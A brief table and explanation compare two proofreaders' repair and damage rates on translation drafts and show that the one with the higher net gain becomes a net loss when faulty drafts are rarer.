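| Proofreader | Faulty drafts repaired | Good drafts damaged | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 50 | 3 of 150 | +12 |
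| B | 26 of 50 | 12 of 150 | +14 |

B has a slightly higher net gain, but it damages good drafts four times as often. If a better translator produced faulty drafts only 10% of the time and these rates stayed the same, A's corrections would still gain 12 good segments per 1,000, while B's would lose 20.
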